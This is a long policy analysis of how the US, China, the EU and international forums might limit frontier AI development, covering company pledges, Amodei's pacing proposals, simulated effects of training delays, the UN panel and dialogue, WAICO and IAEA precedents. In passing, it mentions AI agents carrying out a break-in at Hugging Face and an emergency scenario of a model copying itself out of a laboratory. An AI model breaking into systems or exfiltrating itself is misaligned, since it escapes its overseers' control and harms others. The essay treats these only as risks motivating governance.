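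The EU's AI Act has the longest reach, because it applies to any company that wants European customers, wherever the company trains its models. The European Commission can also order a dangerous model off the market. The accompanying code of practice is one way for a company to show that it complies, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign the code, including Meta, which refused in 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues rightly describe the code as non-binding and open to geopolitical pressure, but their description makes the EU's system sound weaker than it is.

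However, the Act mostly applies once a model reaches the market, so a developer can first use the model privately to write code and run experiments for the next one. China's interim measures similarly exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. SB 53 does cover internal use, but chiefly by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their own risk assessments. None of these laws sets a ceiling on what a company may train, which a mutual limit on development would require.

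The American penalties would not deter a determined company either. A fine of $1 million is about a thousandth of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected the leading training run of 2026 would cost. The two state laws are useful mainly because they force companies to put their safety policies in writing, so that employees, journalists and courts can compare them with what the companies do.

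A treaty would need federal law in the United States, and the outlook for such a law is poor. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator. If Congress did only that, the United States could sign a limit on development and have nobody to enforce it. China has a powerful cyberspace regulator and often directs its companies, so it could carry out a promise more easily, but other countries would find it harder to tell whether it had.

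### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments have also sought voluntary commitments directly from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

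Most companies kept the easiest promise, which was to publish a safety framework. Twelve had done so by March 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation organisation METR. That is a better record than many voluntary pledges have, and it had lasting effects, since SB 53 later made publishing such a framework a legal duty.

The promises about conduct have fared worse. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. There was no independent body to settle the dispute, and the company faced no penalty either way.

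The promise to stop is the one that resembles a treaty, and companies have the most reason to qualify it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is reasonable from the company's point of view, since stopping makes little sense if a less careful competitor carries on. But if every company adds the same condition, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

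The White House tried again on 29 September 2026, when Trump gathered industry leaders to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to a one-page text calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) confirms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu reports that it mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei signed it and called it "a start", whereas Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests that he saw the voluntary pledge as a reason not to legislate.

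### Why few companies may be easier to bind

There is a good case that the industry's concentration makes it easier to regulate. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge argues that regulators need to watch only five to ten of the world's largest companies, each of which attempts a frontier training run once or twice a year. These runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

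Belfield proposes using access to chips to make companies comply. A developer would first have to notify its government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval. A developer that refused would lose the right to buy advanced chips in large numbers. This is a far stronger threat than a $1 million fine, because no company can stay at the frontier without chips. Governments could then apply the same condition abroad by selling chips only to countries that regulate their developers properly. They would also need a way to track the chips, which is a verification problem.

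Trump's accord supports the first half of this argument, because he could seat much of the American industry at one table, which nobody could do with the world's farmers or car owners.

This advantage is temporary, though. Belfield's argument assumes that powerful models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and he accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would undermine it. Abecassis and colleagues note that some open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three months in certain abilities. A rule for ten companies might therefore control today's most dangerous models but leave out the many organisations able to build equivalents a year or two later. It could still allow time to prepare for those later models.

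Concentration also gives each company more bargaining power. A government can close one of a thousand small polluters with little disruption, but it will hesitate to close a company that runs the software for half its ministries and makes up a large part of the stock market. Having few firms makes it easier to identify the parties and write the rules, but enforcement depends on how much the government is willing to lose.

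### When the companies asked for limits

In 2026 many companies gave their consent, at least in public. If companies were the main obstacle, this should have made a large difference.

In July, employees of the leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement describes the same collective action problem among companies that exists among countries. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

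In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had just shown in the Hugging Face break-in how a swarm of agents could behave. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Developers in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would finally try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

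If competing AI developers agree to hold back a product, competition authorities may treat them as a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. So even developers who all want to slow down may be unable to arrange it unless a government exempts them or, better, imposes the same rule on everyone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, and *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds Microsoft. OpenAI's leaders wanted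 developers to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems.

Washington did not accept the offer. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that officials and lawmakers were losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Beijing had already dismissed the September warnings as fearmongering. Between July and December, the companies' requests led to a one-page voluntary document in Washington and no law.

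This is the best evidence that American companies are not the main obstacle to a limit on frontier development, but it isn't conclusive. A company risks little by asking for a law that the government has already refused to pass. The companies also differ from one another and from their investors. Nvidia earns more the faster its customers build, and the pushback against the June order came partly from venture capitalists. A proper test would be a bill with a real chance of passing, because only then would companies have to decide whether to support a limit that would apply to them.

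### Are they asking for their own advantage?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks has made this charge for some time. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September he suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests more mildly that the companies may want rules that protect their position and keep out competitors.

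Anthropic has commercial motives for wanting a slower race. Karpf points out that it was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for one, and a leader gains if everyone slows down together. Both Karpf and Sacks distrust the companies, but Sacks wants fewer rules, while Karpf wants the public to write them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and thinks this is why companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

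The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Audits and evaluators cost large and small companies about the same, so they could well burden a newcomer more than Anthropic. The speed limit would instead burden whoever has the best model and give those behind time to catch up. It would bar a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models.

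Amodei's position on other laws also counts against the charge. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from being sued. An industry seeking protection usually asks for a single national rule and less liability. But an essay does not commit Anthropic to anything, and the bills its lobbyists support will be better evidence.

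A company's motive for supporting a rule matters less to a negotiator than what the rule would do. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits in 1986. It hoped to profit from substitutes, but its support made the following year's Montreal Protocol easier to reach. Governments can accept help from a self-interested company as long as they write the rules themselves and don't let the company choose who enforces them.

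### What one company can do alone

Anthropic accompanied the November essay with two delays to its own work. It is postponing its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve later models.

These steps will change very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic postpones one training run but continues its other research, so its staff can use most of the six weeks productively.

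Waiting periods have more effect because they apply again with each new model. The table shows the predictions of the same group's model of AI progress, as reported by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

| Measure | Predicted delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
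| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

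The two sets of results are not independent, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large. Both sets assume that developers apply the wait consistently. The effect is modest because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might add "an extra year or two". By this estimate, even the longer wait that he wants in law would add about four months. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving towards a precipice in thick fog, and Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He is scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), where he concludes that 50 was too generous and 85 would have been fairer.

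Investors weren't alarmed either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading proves little, but the shares would probably have fallen if the restraint had seriously threatened the company's position.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much a national slowdown could achieve, which matters for whether an international agreement is needed. Amodei regards a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but believes that careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, even a law that bound every American developer would no longer be enough once China caught up, and Washington would need a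 deal with Beijing. If a year or two is enough, domestic law could achieve most of what is needed. Nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe, so a government that relies on domestic law alone is betting on the shorter estimate.

### Building frontier models with public money

Governments could avoid depending on companies by building frontier models themselves, and two proposals show what this would involve.

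Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", their term for roughly the middle powers, build frontier models together. Otherwise, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese suppliers who can cut them off, or fall behind without those suppliers' models. Members would pool compute, talent and data. The compute would include five European "gigafactories", planned for 2027, with at least 100,000 specialised chips each. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Members would also share the high cost of having experts label the data.

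The economic reasoning is sound, because the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it. Ten countries can share one model for little more than one country would pay. A group that included Germany, Japan and Britain could afford a $6.6 billion training run and a $20.6 billion cluster in 2028. The argument from talent is weaker, because the figure of 87 includes researchers who left their home countries and now work for American companies on American salaries. Compute is also a problem, because the G7 countries other than the United States had about 7% of the American total in 2025, and a partnership would have to catch up with developers that keep spending more.

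Belfield proposes a more ambitious American-led partnership with allies and companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies receive technology and contracts according to how much they pay in. Frontier training would gradually move to a few secure sites, and the remaining private projects would eventually join. He judges the allied project more legitimate, safer, more peaceful and less open to misuse than a purely private or purely national one, though he thinks a national project would be more secure. He ranks private development first only on feasibility, where the allied project comes last. He also admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

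Either project would give governments their own staff who know how frontier models behave, which they now lack. That would help them negotiate even if their models never reached the frontier. But neither project by itself would limit AI development. The bridge powers would add another competitor to the race, and Abecassis and colleagues hope it might even overtake the leaders. Belfield's project would bring the American side under public control, which would make it easier for Washington to keep a promise. But he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and Beijing could easily see a giant allied programme with a clear lead as a threat, however peaceful its founders' intentions. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of his five phases, and the project would be more likely to help bring about a treaty if they came first.

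His proposal also dates from September 2024, before Trump returned to office. He proposed that the United States share its most valuable technology with allies, many of which now worry about being cut off from it.

### Signs that companies are the obstacle

A negotiator can often tell from the drafts whether companies are blocking an agreement. If officials from both governments had accepted a clause and it disappears after developers see the text, the developers probably had it removed. The cut from 90 to 30 days in the American order is the kind of change to look for. If a clause was missing from a government's first draft, that government may never have wanted it.

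It also helps to ask the other delegation which law it would use to enforce a limit at home, which authority would apply it and what would happen to a company that refused. A government held back by its companies will often mean well but answer vaguely, and it may ask for a long transition period or propose a voluntary code instead. Technical help, a model law or an offer to share evaluators may then help the talks progress. These offers will not help if the government could bind its companies but chooses not to.

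A company's behaviour is informative when the company gives something up by it. A developer that threatens to move abroad, withholds a model from a regulator or lobbies against a bill it has praised in public is an obstacle, whatever its chief executive writes. If the largest developers accept a binding limit and their government still refuses, as the US government has so far refused the weaker measures they proposed in 2026, the negotiator should stop trying to persuade the companies and find out what the government hopes to gain from the race.

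## Choosing a forum that can carry an agreement

Even if the United States and China agreed on a danger and could make their developers comply, they would still need a forum to write the rules, revise them as models change and deal with anyone who breaks them. The choice of forum determines who may join, who can veto the text and who pays the staff.

A forum for limiting frontier AI has to include both the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, and China, which is the country best placed to catch up. The forum also needs people who understand the models, the ability to change a rule within months, and funding that no single member can cut off. To bind its members, it needs at least a treaty that they write into domestic law, and preferably some penalty for breaking it.

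The candidate forums range from the UN to private talks between two governments. The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, and the OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026.

| Forum | Are both powers in it? | Technical competence | Speed | Money | Power to bind |
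|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Yes, but the US opposes its AI work | A scientific panel that reviews existing research | One two-day dialogue a year | Shrinking budget, large American arrears | None in its AI bodies; both powers hold vetoes in the Security Council |
| AI summits | Usually | Borrowed from outside experts | A declaration every 6–12 months | The host pays | None |
| G7 and OECD | US only | Good on policy and statistics, little on testing | Fairly quick | Secure | Recommendations and peer pressure |
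| Council of Europe convention | US signed, China took no part | Little on frontier models | Slow | Modest | Binding once in force, with wide exceptions |
| Network of AI institutes | US only | The best available | Quick | National budgets | None |
| WAICO | China only | Unproven | Can start with three members | Members' dues and donations | Can vote by two-thirds, with no clear means of enforcement |
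| Bilateral talks | Yes | Depends on whom each side sends | Quick, but either side can walk out | Cheap | Whatever the two sign, with no outside enforcer |

No forum meets all five requirements. The worst mismatch is that the institutes have the best technical staff but do not include China, while the forums that include both powers have hardly any technical staff of their own.

### What happened to the summits

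The number of signatures at the summit series that began at Bletchley tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the promises became weaker.

| Summit | Who signed | Leading AI powers missing | Most relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | A plan to work out thresholds for severe risk |
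| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU | United States | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | None | Voluntary initiatives, many of them on access and skills |

The Seoul summit came closest to supporting a limit on AI development. Such a limit would need risk thresholds, and the ministers at Seoul intended to have proposals for them ready by the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none.

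Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, led the American delegation in New Delhi. On 20 February he told the summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. The United States still signed the summit's declaration, which it could do because the text did not commit it to anything. Negotiators can judge whether such a series is making progress by comparing the most demanding sentence in each text rather than the number of signatories.

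The summits produced useful by-products, including the *International AI Safety Report*, the first AI institutes and the company pledges made at Seoul. But the series has no permanent staff, so nobody is responsible for checking what happened to earlier promises. Each host also sets a new agenda, which is how the subject moved from safety in Britain to investment in France and development in India.

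### American withdrawals and UN cuts

The United States has also left many standing institutions. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of 2026. All 193 UNESCO members adopted the agency's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from another 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected to the UN. Two of these bear directly on AI: the Freedom Online Coalition, which coordinates governments on human rights online, including the effects of AI, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber defences. The order also covered the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for a scientific panel on AI.

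None of these bodies could have limited a frontier model, so the direct loss is small, but the departures show which forums Washington values. It is leaving bodies whose benefits it thinks don't justify membership, and staying where its absence would give China influence. It stayed in the OECD and in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where countries compete over technical standards.

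The UN's regular budget, which excludes peacekeeping and most of the specialised agencies, has also shrunk. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts. In February the United States owed the regular budget $2.19 billion, more than 95% of all unpaid dues.

These cuts do not explain why no agreement exists, because a panel of experts and a two-day meeting cost very little. They would matter a great deal if the UN had to check compliance with an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, employs about 2,500 people.

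### What the UN has built

The UN's work on AI started with the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that member states adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly carried out two of them through Resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United States let the resolution pass by consensus, although it was willing to stand alone that day. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025), the UN's account of the meeting, reports that the United States demanded a vote the same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

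That tolerance lasted about a month. The United States opposed the project at a Security Council debate on 24 September, the day before the dialogue's formal launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. When the Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

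Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. America's allies did not join its opposition to the panel. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea joined, and Britain supported it separately. Of the 193 members, 72 took no part in the vote, so the panel has wide support but not the near-universal backing that "117 to 2" suggests.

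The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) summarises the panel's findings. It reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also reports the panel's warning that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel makes no policy recommendations, because the co-chairs thought these would politicise its work.

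Specialists already knew most of this, and because Bengio chaired both reports, governments should not treat them as two fully independent opinions. The panel's contribution is its standing, since a delegate from a country that had no say in the earlier report can now cite the same facts from a body the General Assembly created.

### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first meeting on AI governance the UN had opened to all its members, and it drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives lower figures, of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. By either count, most of the world's countries took part. The United States attended but sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption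 and economic growth.

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most of the other groups, such as companies and researchers, put safety first. This is a serious obstacle to negotiating a limit on frontier AI at the UN, because only governments can vote there.

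*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, looks for common ground in the delegations' statements. It reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights either, so the split does not simply follow the line between rich and poor countries or between democracies and autocracies. Uruguay is itself a member of the Group of 77 and had spoken for it in February, so a bloc's common text can evidently leave out a position that one of its members holds.

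The scholars found no more agreement on basic principles of governance. Many delegations called for coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. The one theme most of them shared was universal access to the technology, along with the ability to set conditions on it. The scholars think this theme could produce commitments. It would also suit China. *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the country's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke in Geneva on "bridging AI divides".

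According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, both the panel's report and participants in the Geneva conversations acknowledged that capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing risk. But little of this discussion of safety reached the 18-page summary that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the summary: AI holds both promise and risk, gaps in capacity need investment, human rights and especially children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Accepting all four would not limit which models a government could train.

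The UN's AI governance dialogue was never meant to set limits on AI development. *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (Research ICT Africa, 2026) explains that it is not a regulatory body and has no mandate to make binding decisions. It will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when its new co-chairs should try to reach common understandings on priorities. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) points out that including everyone gives the dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

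The dialogue may not have long to solve this problem. Its current mandate covers only one more session, while the panel's members serve until February 2029. Secretary-General António Guterres, who pushed for both bodies, is stepping down after a decade in office. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore consider the choice of his successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*.

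### Smaller clubs

A smaller group can usually agree on more, if it includes the right states. The Council of Europe came closest to producing binding rules. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, after negotiations that also included the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members. GPPi, a Berlin policy institute, notes that the convention, unlike the earlier declarations, legally binds the states that ratify it, though the negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus.

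Those trade-offs removed most of what matters for frontier AI. The convention allows exceptions for national security and does not cover national defence. According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, it also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for general use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it privately without the convention applying. Magliveras (2026) pointed out in August that no state had ratified the convention two years after it opened for signature.

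The G7 moves faster, but it is not moving towards a limit on frontier AI. At their summit in Évian in June 2026, the leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 scheme under which developers report how they manage risks. The OECD runs that scheme and has a taxonomy of AI incidents, so it could help write the definitions in an agreement, but China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7.

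China is also not a member of the network of AI institutes, which started in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The institutes have tested models together and could supply the technical annex to a treaty, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

China has built its own forum, WAICO. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xinhuanet reported in November that the number of founding members had risen to 38 and that China had been the first to ratify.

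On paper, WAICO can make decisions without unanimity, which the UN dialogue cannot do. Its council tries for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. But the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two make a quorum, and if one of them abstains, the other can decide alone. Magliveras warns that the organisation could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

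WAICO can accept contributions from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. A frontier developer could therefore help fund the body that coordinates rules on frontier AI.

For now, WAICO focuses mainly on development. Its agreement limits it to civilian AI, and its functions include matching supply with demand, building capacity and coordinating standards. Participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues report called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Their criticism that it had few African members is less convincing, because Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African states among the 29 original members.

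The United States also has its own group, Pax Silica, a nonbinding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so smaller states do not yet have to choose between them. If they did, the United States and China would each have a forum of friendly states but no forum in which to negotiate with each other.

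### Are the institutions weak because states want them weak?

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, distinguish problems caused by rivalry between states from problems with the institutions themselves. Rivalry makes states doubt one another's promises. The institutions have many more members than their procedures were designed for, and their mandates overlap. Since good institutions help manage rivalry by giving rivals a place to exchange information, these institutional problems make rivalry worse.

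The causation could therefore run in both directions. Even if the UN had a full budget, no arrears and majority voting, the American objection in February would still stand. The delegate objected that the UN might "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition", not that it was slow or short of money. Repairing the UN would strengthen this objection, because a UN that worked well would be more able to regulate.

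China's support for the UN is weaker evidence than it seems that China would accept limits on its AI development. The forum it backs cannot inspect Chinese laboratories, and China asks that forum to make capacity-building its core task. Nobody has yet tested whether China would back a UN body with the power to restrict Chinese developers.

Institutional weakness does matter where rivalry is absent. China and Russia cannot be responsible for the Council of Europe convention's missing ratifications, because neither has signed it. Every UNESCO member formally supported the agency's recommendation, yet Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice. The recommendation is not binding, so the others faced no consequences and had no particular reason to do the work.

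The powers' unwillingness better explains why there is no limit on frontier development, since they have not accepted one in any forum, including their own bilateral talks. Weak institutions better explain why the modest measures that states do agree on so often have little effect.

### How rivals founded the nuclear agency

The founding of the IAEA is the best historical evidence that rivals can build a serious institution. President Eisenhower proposed an agency for peaceful nuclear energy in December 1953, and the Soviet Union was hostile at first. But a conference at the UN adopted the agency's statute on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising against Soviet control began. The statute entered into force in July 1957, with both superpowers as members.

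The new agency was weak. Roberts and colleagues note that it gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. The agency had existed for eleven years by then, so when the superpowers finally wanted inspections, it had the staff, rules and membership to carry them out. This is a good argument for keeping the UN panel and the network of institutes alive, even though neither can impose limits today.

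The precedent is less encouraging as a way to restrain the leading powers. Washington and Moscow could agree because they both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, and the treaty let them keep their own. A similar agreement on AI would stop the rest of the world from building frontier models and leave the United States and China free to continue. The superpowers negotiated limits on their own strategic weapons bilaterally, and reached the first in 1972. Those talks are at least as relevant as the IAEA to getting the United States and China to limit their own development.

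Roberts and colleagues doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work. They point out that there was broad agreement on the existential danger of nuclear weapons, that AI affects far more areas of policy, and that it lacks the same physical bottlenecks. They also warn that large technology companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture such an agency. The bottleneck objection is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general, because the largest training runs depend on chips from very few suppliers. Overall, the objections are strongest against a body that tries to govern every use of AI, and much weaker against one that counts chips and reviews a dozen training runs a year.

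### Can many partial arrangements do the job?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single forum. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue for a "network of networks", in which summits, institutes, standards bodies and regional organisations each do part of the work. If one fails or slows down, others carry on. Several can try different approaches to the same problem, and governments can copy the best. The paper's main example is the internet, which has no central governing body and relies on a loose collection of technical organisations to keep its parts working together.

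Roberts and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from climate policy. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed, governments relied less on one central bargain and encouraged action by cities, companies and individual states, with the IPCC supplying common facts. Roberts and colleagues want AI bodies to coordinate better and avoid duplicating one another's work, because otherwise companies can "forum shop" by choosing the least demanding standards body.

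These arguments are good for standards, research and help for poorer countries, but much weaker for a limit on development. Internet protocols more or less enforce themselves, because a company that ignores them cannot connect to anyone, whereas whoever ignores a limit on frontier AI gets ahead. The climate comparison fails for a related reason. The planet warms less if even half the world cuts its emissions, but if half the frontier developers stop, the others can still build the dangerous model, and may face less competition. Kerry and colleagues accept part of this, writing that no broader consensus on military AI is possible without agreement between the United States and China.

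Mengesha (2026) makes a more modest case in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. He thinks existing policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how everyone would respond if prevention failed, so he proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

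Mengesha argues that this kind of transparency may improve coordination substantially without any legal commitment. He cites experiments with games modelled on climate change, in which players must together invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses because each expects the others to hold back, even if they would all prefer to cooperate and understand the stakes. By this reasoning, the thresholds promised at Seoul would have been useful even in a nonbinding text, because every government would have had the same ones to watch.

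The registry would be easier to set up in one country than between rivals. Mengesha suggests that participants might post bonds and lose them if they failed to act on their own triggers. A national regulator could collect such a bond from a company, but nobody could collect one from the United States or China. The two governments could still exchange plans for a few scenarios, which would require little of either. Mengesha would judge such arrangements by whether they improve on no coordination. That standard is fair for incident response but too low for a limit on development, where a partial arrangement may lead governments to believe wrongly that they have dealt with a danger.

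A sensible division of labour would give each task to the forum that can already do it. The UN panel can supply facts that poorer countries trust. The institutes can write tests, if they find a way to work with Chinese experts. The two powers would have to negotiate any limit between themselves, then bring in the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment. A wider body could give the agreement legitimacy and eventually provide inspectors. Participants in the Brookings discussion expected little from the General Assembly unless the two powers cooperated on specific issues. One compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor.

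### Telling a bad forum from an unwilling state

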